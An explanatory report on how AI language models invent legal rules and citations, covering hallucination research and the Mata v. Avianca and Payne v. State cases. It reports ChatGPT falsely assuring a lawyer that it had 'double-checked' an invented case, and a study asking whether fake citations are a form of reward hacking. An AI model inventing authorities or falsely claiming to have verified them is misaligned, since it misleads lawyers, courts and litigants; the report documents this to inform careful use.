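# How rules invented by AI systems enter courts, agencies and companies

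## What an invented rule is and how language models produce one

Chatbots and other AI writing tools run on large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text how text usually continues and then produce more of it. They sometimes describe a law, court decision or company policy that does not exist. Lawyers have put such inventions into court filings, and some have appeared in judges' orders. They are examples of hallucination, also called confabulation, in which a model produces a fluent statement that has no basis in any source, without intent to deceive.

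In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested an AI research tool on Westlaw, one of the two databases that dominate American legal research. One answer cited a paragraph in the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure under which deadlines are "jurisdictional", which means roughly that a court cannot excuse a missed one. The Rules contain no such paragraph. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that deadlines under a related provision were not jurisdictional, so the invented paragraph probably also stated the opposite of the actual law.

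A norm is a statement of what must, may or must not be done, such as a law, a policy or a procedure. An invented rule is a norm that an AI system presents as being in force, although no body with the power to make it ever did. The bankruptcy paragraph is an example. An invented fact is a false statement about what happened or what was found, such as a description of a study that nobody carried out. In law, an authority is a source, such as a statute or an earlier decision, cited to support a legal claim. An invented authority is a cited case, statute, quotation or holding (the point of law that a court decided) that does not exist. A misattributed authority is a real source cited for something that is not in it.

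Invented authorities and invented rules often appear together, but either can occur without the other. A lawyer may cite a made-up decision for a principle that dozens of real decisions support, in which case the principle is sound and only the citation is false. A brief may also cite a real decision for a holding it never contained. This introduces an invented rule that a search for the case name won't expose, because the case exists.

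An invented rule is also a false claim that some legislature, court, agency or company made the rule. Readers can check this claim against records, which they can't do for a claim that a rule is fair. Finding the text shows that the rule exists, but failing to find it is strong evidence that the rule was invented only if the records are nearly complete.

An invented rule usually passes through several steps before it causes any harm. The system states the rule, and a person repeats it in a brief, an email or a draft. Adoption occurs when a person or body with power acts on the rule or repeats it as its own. Others may then copy it from the adopter. Many inventions are never adopted. The scholar Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions on AI inventions, lists a dispute from November 2025, *Small Moves Canada Inc. v. Garner*, in which a lawyer relied on a "British Columbia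 Fraudulent Transactions Act". The tribunal found that no such Act exists and declined to consider the fraud claims based on it, so the rule was not adopted. Charlotin marks the use of AI in that case as implied, which is weaker than established. In the same month, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed an order in a matter where an invention had already been adopted. Charlotin names a judge as the apparent user of AI in that matter and records two false quotations from case law.

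### Why models invent authority

Language models can invent citations partly because a citation's format is easier to reproduce than its numbers. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, break down the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). It lists, in order, the parties' names, the volume, the series of law reports, the first page of the decision, the page that supports the point, the court and the year. A model that has seen this pattern many thousands of times reproduces it easily. The volume number roughly tracks the year, but nothing about the parties or their dispute predicts that the decision starts on page 762. A model that has not retained the page number can still produce a plausible one, and the result looks just like a real citation.

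Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical account of how training leads to this. They begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of its text, and compare writing with an easier task: sorting statements into valid ones and errors, when half of the statements come from true training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then prove a lower bound on the share of errors in what the model writes:

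error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid statements ÷ erroneous statements) − δ

The middle term is tiny when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with page numbers. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. So where a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, it will also write false ones, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

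The argument gives a usable estimate of the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues do not discuss case law, but the page numbers of rarely cited decisions are much like the birthdays of obscure people.

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models in Arabic and English on the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, and its Saudi counterpart. In both languages, the models were nearly perfect on the GDPR but invented most of their citations to the Saudi law. Language therefore explains little of the difference, which more likely comes from how much text about each law the models had seen. The models also invented rules, moving deadlines from the implementing regulations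 into the statute and supplying content for repealed articles. They gave 91% of their inventions a confidence of 0.8 or more, so asking a model how sure it was would have caught few of them.

Pretraining explains why a model lacks the right answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that test scoring explains why it guesses instead of saying "I don't know". Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages a tenth of a point by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so guessing scores better at any confidence above zero. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong, and developers tune models to do well on such tests. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a mistake loses nine points,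 guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

Experiments only partly support this argument about incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models straight from pretraining with versions of the same models after post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants. Adding a request for at least two citations raised the share of answers with an invented or misused citation from 34% to 74% in the post-trained versions. In the pretrained versions, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, though partly because those models seldom cite anything. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length is not the main cause. The pattern held for American federal case law as well as for science and medicine.

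Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase invention most steeply for obscure but real sources, where the incentive to bluff is strongest, but the increase was not steepest there. The main result could equally well come from models simply following the request for citations, and the study tested only open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters. Still, the finding bears directly on legal work, because lawyers normally ask for supporting authority in their prompts.

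Models asked for legal authority almost always name some. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on reconstructing, without search, the authorities that real American opinions relied on. No model scored above 7 out of 100. On the tasks that called for naming a citation or a case, 20 of the 21 models named a specific authority in more than 94% of their low-scoring answers instead of admitting doubt. The study's design inflates this figure. The answer key held only what the original court had cited, so some answers marked wrong were real cases, and the instructions told the models to list citations directly. When also instructed to admit uncertainty, the models confidently invented citations less often, but the citations they still gave were no more accurate.

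### Five kinds of citation error

Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real court filings into five types, as groundwork for a test of citation-checking software.

| Type | What is wrong | Example from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | The citation matches no decision | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" in a Nevada federal court |
| Name mismatch | Name and number belong to different cases | An attorney cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
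| Wrong page | The case is right but the page does not support the point | A constructed example: page 511 in place of page 514 |
| Misquotation | The quoted words are not in the decision | A plaintiff quoted *Chambers v. NASCO* on courts' power "to police themselves", in a sentence the decision does not contain |
| Misstated content | The case is real but does not support the claim | A brief cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* on what a defamation plaintiff must show about the words used, a point the decision does not address |

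A wrong page number wastes a reader's time but leaves the rule intact, while a non-existent case or a misstated holding can add a rule that no court ever laid down. A misstated holding is harder to catch than a non-existent case because the checker has to open the decision and read it. One citation can combine several of these errors.

### How often models do it

To see whether newer models invent less, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The prompts asked for documents like those in which courts had already found inventions. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up each one in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of American opinions. They counted a citation as invented if no such case existed or if the name and number did not match. They did not count wrong pages,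 misquotations or misstated holdings, so the results are lower bounds.

The early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would contain at least one invented citation about 12% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and about 49% of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also put more citations into each document.

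It is unclear why the error rate went back up. The argument from rare facts predicts more errors on obscure cases, but newer models' use of such cases does not explain the increase very well. GPT-4o models drew on the least-cited cases, with a median of 105 later citations compared with more than 500 for GPT-3.5, yet a GPT-4o release had the lowest error rate.

Each of the eight models was once the default for free ChatGPT accounts, so they are a fair choice for studying what people without a lawyer are likely to use, but a poor guide to the strongest paid systems. The series also stops in late 2025. Later measurements use different tasks and can't be added to it, but they show that the problem persists. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion with the holding of a cited case blanked out, and asked them to pick the missing holding from a list. In 1,670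 of the items, the right holding was absent and the correct answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 model) to 86% (the much older GPT-4o-mini) of those items. These were mostly cheap models on their lowest reasoning setting, and stronger ones might well do better.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 recent models on Colombian law without internet access. Only about half of the norms the models cited were correct, and the rest were either the wrong norm or one that does not exist. The best model answered about 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness on written-answer questions.

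Access to a legal database helps, though the best-known figures on this are old. Many legal research tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the user's question. Magesh and colleagues put about 200 questions to three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often. They counted any answer that contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. This definition is much broader than the one Liu and colleagues used, so the 33% and the 6.57% are not comparable. Some of the questions also contained deliberate false premises.

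The tests date from 2024, so they don't cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel in *U.S. v. Farris*, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*. One brief is not enough to estimate an error rate. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that most of the inventions reported in court have come from consumer chatbots and few from commercial research platforms.

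### The record of detected cases

Charlotin's database is the main public record of what reaches the courts. It held 912 cases in November 2025 and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Demir reports that it had grown to 2,203 matters by October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. Courts were raising their sanctions during this growth. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. Invented statutes and regulations have their own category, "fabricated legal norm", which is much smaller than the one for invented case law but appears regularly. At least four decisions from Canada, the United States and two Australian states in the first three weeks of November 2025 carry that label.

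Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes only decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use was alleged but never confirmed. A few doubtful entries still qualify. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, for example, the court later accepted an audit suggesting that the errors had a human source.

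The omissions are probably far more numerous. For a case to enter the database, somebody has to notice the invention, the court has to discuss it more than in passing, and Charlotin has to learn of the decision. Whether anyone notices often depends on the other side having a competent lawyer. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a Connecticut case with three invented decisions, the opponent had no lawyer, and the case might have gone unrecorded if the court had not investigated by itself. The database also misses invented rules that everyone in the courtroom believed, and those that a chatbot gave to a customer or a clerk who never went to court. Because it does not count the filings that used AI without mishap, its growth cannot show whether invention has become more common per filing or whether more people now use AI and more judges look for the signs.

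## Mata v. Avianca: invented airline decisions in a brief and in the law databases

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first widely reported American case in which a lawyer relied on court decisions that an AI system had invented. On 27 August 2019, a metal serving cart struck passenger Roberto Mata's left knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. He sued in a New York state court in July 2020, but the airline had filed for bankruptcy that May, and in the United States a bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor. According to *Memorandum of Law* (Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger, 2023), written on behalf of Mata's lawyers, the two sides dropped the suit after the bankruptcy ended so that Mata could refile it. He did so in February 2022, almost two and a half years after the injury.

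Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers answered that New York's three-year limit applied instead, or that Avianca's bankruptcy had "tolled" (paused) the two-year limit. The Eastern District of New York had rejected the same tolling argument in a real case against American Airlines, *Ireland v. AMR Corporation* (2014), holding that the airline's bankruptcy did not extend the two years. One federal trial court does not bind another, so a lawyer could still have argued honestly for tolling.

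Steven Schwartz, who had run the case from the start, had practiced law for about 30 years, almost entirely in state courts and agencies. He was not admitted to practice in the federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers while Schwartz did the research. Their firm used Fastcase instead of the more expensive Westlaw or LexisNexis, and a billing error had cut off most of its access to federal cases. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had heard about from his children and press articles and thought was a kind of search engine.

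In the 2023 sanctions ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel quoted prompts that Schwartz gave ChatGPT. The first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had tolled the Convention's time limit. ChatGPT answered that the matter depended on the law of the country where the passenger sued, then stated tolling as the rule without citing a supporting case. Schwartz next asked for case law, then for "specific holdings" and "more cases", and ChatGPT generated them. He did not ask, in any of the research prompts that Castel quoted, whether any court had rejected the argument.

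On 1 March 2023 LoDuca filed the resulting brief, the *Affirmation in Opposition*. The main case it cited was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Schwartz had seen only excerpts of the decisions that ChatGPT generated. LoDuca read the brief for style and grammar, did not look up anything it cited, and signed it under penalty of perjury. Castel found that even the real decisions, except for one and part of another, did not support the points for which the brief cited them.

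### From the first challenge to the sanction

Avianca's lawyers looked up the citations, and their reply of 15 March named seven decisions that they could not locate. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz did read it, but neither lawyer withdrew the brief. At a later hearing, Schwartz told the judge he had believed that ChatGPT was drawing on "some source I did not have access to" (Fortune, 2023).

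Castel also searched for the cases and could not find several of them. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got an extra week by falsely writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. Two of the nine decisions were real, and Schwartz printed them from Fastcase. He could not find a third, and he went back to ChatGPT for copies of the other six. It generated partial texts, which LoDuca filed under oath on 25 April with a note that they might not be complete. Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, noticed that the first five attachments were scanned screenshots that still showed an arrow from ChatGPT's interface.

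The *Varghese* text looked like an appeals court opinion, with a caption, a docket number (the court's file number) and a panel of three judges, but its details did not match the records.

| Detail in the invented opinion | What the records show |
|---|---|
| A party named Varghese | The Eleventh Circuit had had no such party since its electronic filing began in 2010 |
| Docket number 18-13694 | The number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General* |
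| Volume 925, page 1339 of the Federal Reporter | The page falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court |
| Judges Jordan, Rosenbaum and Higginbotham | All three are real, but Higginbotham belongs to the Fifth Circuit |
| A quotation from *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | That page holds *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |

Higginbotham's name was weaker evidence of invention than it seems, because he does sometimes sit with the Eleventh Circuit as a visiting judge. The text of *Varghese* was much stronger evidence. It opened as a claim by Susan Varghese over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then became a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight, and broke off without a conclusion. Another of the six cases, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as a precedent. Maulsby and colleagues argued that the cases "were not immediately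 suspect" because the captions, judges and citations looked genuine. The format did look genuine, but anyone who read a page or two of *Varghese* would have seen that its story was inconsistent.

On 4 May, in an *Order to Show Cause*, Castel told LoDuca to explain why the court should not sanction him. Three weeks later, Schwartz disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, saying it was to "supplement" his research. At the hearing on 8 June, he conceded that he had done no other research, apart from a failed attempt to use Fastcase.

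The sanction depended on what the lawyers had known. Lawyers get 21 days to withdraw a filing when an opponent asks for sanctions, but not when a judge raises the violation himself. In that case the law therefore requires bad faith, not just carelessness. Maulsby and colleagues argued that Schwartz had never known the cases to be false. Castel replied that a person who strongly suspects a fact and avoids confirming it can count as knowing it. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it, and let the April affidavit go to the court without mentioning this. Castel gave the lawyers' persistence more weight than the original mistake, writing that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean after Avianca's reply or the April orders.

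On 22 June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm. He also ordered them to send letters about the ruling to Mata and to every judge whom the invented opinions named as author. He did not order an apology, since a forced one would not be sincere. The lawyers had still not asked to withdraw the brief. Avianca did not seek its legal fees, so the $5,000 does not include what the airline spent exposing the fake decisions.

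The tolling argument failed as well. According to a summary by the case-brief site Lexplug, Castel held that the two-year limit is a strict condition for suing and that a bankruptcy does not pause it. The invented rule appeared in a signed brief, but the court did not adopt it.

### Why ChatGPT could not confirm its own citation

Schwartz's affidavit of 25 May included screenshots of his exchange with ChatGPT, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. He asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, and the answer was yes. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT produced an apology and the statement that, "upon double-checking", the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. It produced the same assurance about the other cases.

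Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when this happened. In the May affidavit, he presented the exchange as a reason he had trusted the citations. In a 6 June declaration, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, he wrote that he had asked only after the 4 May order, when he already suspected that *Varghese* was invented. The memorandum by Maulsby and colleagues contains both versions. In one passage Schwartz saw no need to doubt the assurance, and in another he already understood that the case did not exist. Castel counted the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

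Whichever account is true, the answer was almost worthless as evidence. A "yes" helps only if real cases get it more often than invented ones do. In the terms of probability theory, the odds that the case exists after a "yes" are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

chance of "yes" if the case is real ÷ chance of "yes" if it is invented

If the model confirms real and invented cases about equally often, the ratio is close to 1 and a confirmation barely changes the odds that a case is real. There was good reason to expect this. Willison points out that ChatGPT could not double-check anything, and suspects that its training text was full of exchanges in which people answered "are you sure?" by saying they had checked. ChatGPT's confirmation also came from the same learned patterns as its original answer, so whatever gap had let it invent *Varghese* was still there when Schwartz asked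 about the case.

When Willison asked ChatGPT for a complete summary of *Varghese* on 27 May, it sometimes produced a realistic one and sometimes replied that it could find no information about the case. Such conflicting answers could have warned a user who asked repeatedly, though the model may have changed since Schwartz used it. Consistent answers would still have been weak evidence that the case was real.

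Searches of records that did not depend on ChatGPT settled the matter. Avianca's lawyers searched Westlaw and then looked up the docket numbers in PACER, the federal courts' public filing system. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit searched the court's own list of parties. Each search should have found *Varghese* if it were real. Schwartz had also searched for the citation and found nothing, but he reasoned that the decision might be unpublished or hard to get. Castel could not establish whether Schwartz ran this search before the March brief or only before the April affidavit.

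### The Varghese opinion in Westlaw and Lexis

Even people who knew the cases were fake had trouble keeping them out of legal documents. Maulsby and colleagues wrote a memorandum defending Schwartz, and its first version listed *Varghese* and two other invented cases among the real ones in its table of authorities. Castel called this an innocent mistake, which the lawyers had caught and corrected themselves.

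Castel then created a larger problem of the same kind when he attached the *Varghese* text to his ruling as an appendix, with a watermark telling readers not to cite or quote it as legal authority. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) recounts that both Westlaw and Lexis took in the full text of the appendix along with the ruling and added links to the citations inside it. The watermark offers much less protection in that form, because a researcher can find the text through a search and copy a passage without seeing the original page. Within a few days both companies had replaced the text with a picture of the appendix and added disclaimers.

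When a decision discusses invented or misrepresented authority, the companies now leave the citation in the opinion, since it is part of the court record, but remove the link and place a notice at the top. Westlaw's notice appears within a day or two of the decision. It describes "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and adds that they are not attributable to the court. That wording fits *Mata*, but it would be wrong for an order in which the judge's own text contained the invented authority.

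Lexis was changing its notice in June 2026. The new one warns of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and has a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. Lexis also plans to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see which kind of error it contains. Lexis's four error categories are close to the types Liu and colleagues used, except that Lexis has no category for a wrong page.

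On 5 June 2026, UNC Law Library counted 889 decisions with the older Lexis disclaimer, 673 of them federal, and 797 with Westlaw's, 645 of them federal. Charlotin's database then held 1,058 American cases. The three figures come from different collections and use different criteria, so their differences do not show how many decisions the companies failed to mark. Nor do they show the number of invented citations, since one decision may discuss many.

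Removing the links has proved harder than adding the notices. Both databases have sometimes linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation. This can happen when software matches only the volume and page. In *Mata*, the invented *Petersen v. Iran Air* was cited to volume 905, page 121 of the Federal Supplement, second series, where a real decision, *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, begins. Such software would send a reader who clicks on *Petersen* to *ISS Marine*.

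A wrong link does more harm than a missing one because researchers treat links as a sign that a case exists. In a statement about its citation service, Shepard's, LexisNexis (2025) told customers that they "should only trust linked citations" and that the service doesn't link unverified ones. This advice was not fully safe, given the faults that UNC Law Library describes, though LexisNexis also told users to check every linked citation before relying on it. Lexis's new system is supposed to prevent links to citations suspected of being invented. As of June 2026, Westlaw had not announced an equivalent, though UNC Law Library expected one.

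The containment of *Varghese* seems to have worked. By June 2026, other courts had cited Castel's ruling 289 times according to Lexis and 265 times according to Westlaw, but only one other court had cited *Varghese*. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 invented quotations and named *Varghese* as an early example of the problem. The available count covers only citations by courts, so it leaves out briefs that no judge discussed. The fame of *Varghese* probably helped contain it, since few invented cases get a judge's watermark and worldwide press coverage.

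## Payne v. State: from a prosecutor's draft into a judge's order

Invented cases got further in *Payne v. State*, a Georgia murder case, than they had in *Mata*. A prosecutor drafted an order that cited several of them, and the trial judge signed it. American trial judges often ask a lawyer for one side, usually the winning side, to write a proposed order for the judge to sign. The judge may edit or reject the draft, and the opposing lawyer normally gets a copy. Once signed, the order has the same force as a ruling the judge wrote alone.

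Busy courts use proposed orders because they save a lot of work. About ten of the 37 pages in the *Payne* draft summarized testimony, citing a trial transcript of more than 1,500 pages. The drawback is that an advocate chooses the authorities and the wording. Georgia lets a trial judge act as a "thirteenth juror", weighing the evidence personally and ordering a new trial if the verdict seems wrong. The prosecutor's draft contained a sentence in which "this Court" declined to do so. The ethics blogger Currier quotes a 2025 comment from the legal news site Above the Law that it was only a matter of time before a "busy or apathetic judge" approved such a draft without checking its citations.

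In May 2019 Hannah Payne, then 21, saw a pickup truck driven by Kenneth Herring hit a semi-trailer and leave the scene. She called 911, followed Herring against the dispatcher's instructions, blocked his truck and shot him dead in a confrontation. A jury convicted her of murder and other charges in December 2023, and she is serving life in prison plus 13 years. Her new lawyers argued that her trial lawyer had overlooked two possible defenses, citizen's arrest and defense of others, as Court TV reported in *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026).

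To get a new trial on this ground, Payne had to meet the test in *Strickland v. Washington*, a 1984 US Supreme Court decision. She had to prove that her lawyer's work was unreasonably poor and show a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the result. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026) quotes her argument on the second point, that the jurors had heard only about self-defense. Self-defense could not justify blocking Herring's truck, so in her view they had no choice but to convict.

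### From the first brief to the signed order

Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, opposed the request for a new trial. She later described her drafting in an affidavit attached to Mosley and Leslie's *Supplemental Brief of Appellee by the District Attorney* (2026). For her first brief, filed on 2 May 2025, she used ordinary legal research and AI tools, which she did not name. Many of the citations the tools returned were accurate, so she assumed the others were too and did not look them up.

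Leslie filed an amended brief on 8 August, two days after the hearing, and a supplemental brief on 19 August. She wrote that the new citations the AI tools produced for the supplemental brief were all sound, but that she had accidentally reintroduced bad ones from her earlier briefs. By then the errors were spreading through ordinary copying, so a more accurate AI tool would not have removed them.

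After the hearing, Judge Jewel Scott told Leslie to prepare a proposed order. On 28 August, Leslie emailed it to Scott, Scott's staff attorney and Payne's lawyer, Andrew Fleischman. The staff attorney confirmed receipt about ten minutes later. The draft contained all nine citations that the Supreme Court of Georgia would question the following March.

| Authority | Fault | What Leslie cited it for |
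|---|---|---|
| *Reynolds v. State* | No such case | Georgia courts apply the *Strickland* test |
| *Harbuck v. State* | No such case | A citizen's arrest must take place immediately |
| *Jones v. State* (2008) and *Hughes v. State* | No such cases | Leaving out an unsupported jury instruction does no harm |
| *Manzano v. State*, *Durden v. State* and *Lang v. State* | Real cases with invented quotations | An instruction on justification makes one on citizen's arrest unnecessary |
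| *Nelson v. State* | Real case that does not support the point | No citizen's arrest instruction is needed if the defendant did not see the crime |
| *Davis v. State* (1998) | Real case that does not support the point | Deadly force in an arrest must be reasonable and necessary |

*Reynolds* does not exist, but Georgia courts do apply *Strickland*, so citing it added no false rule. The invented quotations from *Manzano*, *Durden* and *Lang* mattered more. The jury had heard an instruction on justification, the general defense that a use of force was lawful. If that instruction already covered citizen's arrest, Payne had lost nothing when her lawyer failed to ask for a separate one. Leslie cited only these three cases for the rule that a justification instruction covers citizen's arrest, and none of the opinions contains the quotation attributed to it.

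Scott's order refusing a new trial was dated 11 September 2025 and filed the next day. It was four pages shorter than the draft and carried a note that the court had reviewed and edited it. Leslie found revisions on more than 20 pages, but all nine faulty citations remained. Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* found the same number of citations in the draft and the order. Somebody in the judge's chambers read the draft closely enough to change its wording, but apparently either did not look up the cases or did not act on the result.

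Fleischman had even longer to find the errors. He had almost four months between Leslie's first brief and the proposed order, then another two weeks before Scott's order. His client also had the most to gain from exposing the invented quotations. He later apologized to the justices for missing them, saying, "I sometimes don't read all the cases cited in my opponent's brief."

The district attorney's office could also have checked the citations before filing. The elected district attorney, Tasha Mosley, was named on the briefs, but Leslie's affidavit mentions no colleague who checked them. She afterward announced safeguards that included a second reader "where practicable".

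### The justices' questions and the three counts

Payne appealed to the Supreme Court of Georgia, where Leslie filed the State's brief on 16 December 2025. That brief also contained false and misattributed authorities. The justices heard argument on 18 March 2026 and let both sides finish before raising the problem with the citations, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist* (2026).

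Chief Justice Nels Peterson told Leslie that Scott's order cited at least five cases that did not exist. At least five more citations did not support the points they were cited for, and three of those included invented quotations. He asked whether these citations had been in the version she gave the trial court. Leslie answered that she did not believe so, then said they were not, and added that the order "was revised". Peterson pointed out that the nonexistent cases were also in her first brief against a new trial. She said she was not aware of that and offered to look into it.

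Two days later the court ordered the State to explain nine citations in Scott's order and hand over the proposed order, along with all communication about it between the prosecutors and the trial court. The proposed order showed that Leslie's answer was wrong. On 27 March she admitted that the citations came from AI research and that she had not verified them.

The case produced three separate counts of faulty authorities:

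- The court named nine in Scott's order. Four of these cases did not exist, three were real cases with invented quotations, and two were real cases that did not support the point.
- Leslie admitted twelve more in her briefs to the trial court.
- She withdrew nine from the State's appeal brief.

The three lists have 30 entries but contain 28 different authorities. *Rumph v. State* is in the list of twelve twice, because Leslie cited it in two briefs, and *Mahan v. State* is both in that list and among the nine she withdrew.

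Leslie's corrections also contained mistakes. She listed *Bryant v. State* as a case that did not support her point, but the court found that it appeared not to exist. That probably explains why Peterson had spoken of five nonexistent cases when the court's written list contained only four. The justices also found a misattributed case that she had missed, *Hamm v. State*, in both her trial briefing and Scott's order. The affidavit gives *Jones* and *Hughes* the same volume and page, although *Hughes* had a different citation in the draft.

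Leslie maintained that the errors did not undermine the State's arguments or Scott's decision. That is plausible for part of the order. Scott had also accepted the argument that no evidence supported a citizen's arrest, which a court can check against the trial record and real precedent. The argument that the justification instruction was enough is weaker, because all the quoted support for it was invented. Leslie did not repeat that argument in the March brief, and the justices did not decide whether real Georgia cases support it.

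### The ruling of 5 May 2026

In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated Scott's order and sent the case back for a new one. The new order must not contain invented or misattributed citations, and neither side's lawyer may prepare it. Justice Benjamin Land wrote for the court that the false filings had "sidetracked" it from deciding Payne's appeal. The court urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully and to bear in mind that the lawyer might have used AI, but it did not ban proposed orders in general.

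The justices suspended Leslie from practicing before their court for six months. To return, she must complete 12 hours of training in ethics, brief writing and the use of AI, in addition to the training Georgia lawyers normally need, and then petition for reinstatement. The justices based the sanction partly on their Rule 7, which makes lawyers responsible for checking that their filings are accurate. No rule of the court forbids the responsible use of AI.

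The court also admonished Leslie and the district attorney's office. Justice Shawn Ellen LaGrua, joined by Justice Verda Colvin, agreed with much of the decision but objected to admonishing Mosley, arguing that a district attorney must be able to trust her staff. Mosley (2026) had already apologized to the court in a letter, announced an AI policy and disciplined Leslie, including by suspending her and filing a grievance with the State Bar. The majority replied that it had admonished the office, not Mosley personally, because Leslie filed the papers on the office's behalf.

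The justices disagreed about who should answer for an employee's unchecked work. The majority's view seems more likely to prevent a repeat, since the office decides whether a second person checks a brief before filing. Mosley disciplined Leslie only after the justices had found the problem.

The court did not admonish Scott, though it left room in a footnote for proceedings by other bodies, including the Judicial Qualifications Commission, which handles complaints against judges. Fleischman, dissatisfied with the remedy, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court*, 2026) that his client would spend "months or years more in prison waiting for a resolution". A new order might still refuse her a new trial, and she would then have to appeal again.

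In October 2026, judges in Cherokee County, also in the Atlanta area, began requiring lawyers to disclose any use of AI in court filings. WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026) linked the change to the Payne case. A disclosure might have made Scott's chambers more suspicious of Leslie's draft, but someone would still have had to look up the cases it cited.

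### Shahid v. Esaam: a divorce order with two invented cases

Georgia's courts had a warning about ten weeks before Scott's order. On 30 June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with a signed order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Leslie had filed her first brief by then, but not her August briefs or the proposed order.

Sufyan Esaam obtained a final divorce judgment in July 2022 after notifying his wife, Nimat Shahid, only by publishing a notice. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her. The court refused. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote that the order appeared to be the work of Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, who had cited the same two cases in her response to Shahid's request. The appeals court did not determine who had put the cases in the order, and it only suspected that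 Lynch had used AI.

All seven cases in Lynch's response appear to be invented, so looking up any one of them would have exposed the problem. A quick check was less likely to work in *Payne*, where Leslie's draft cited about 50 cases, five of which appear not to exist. Someone who checked only whether five randomly chosen cases existed would have missed all the invented ones more than half the time.

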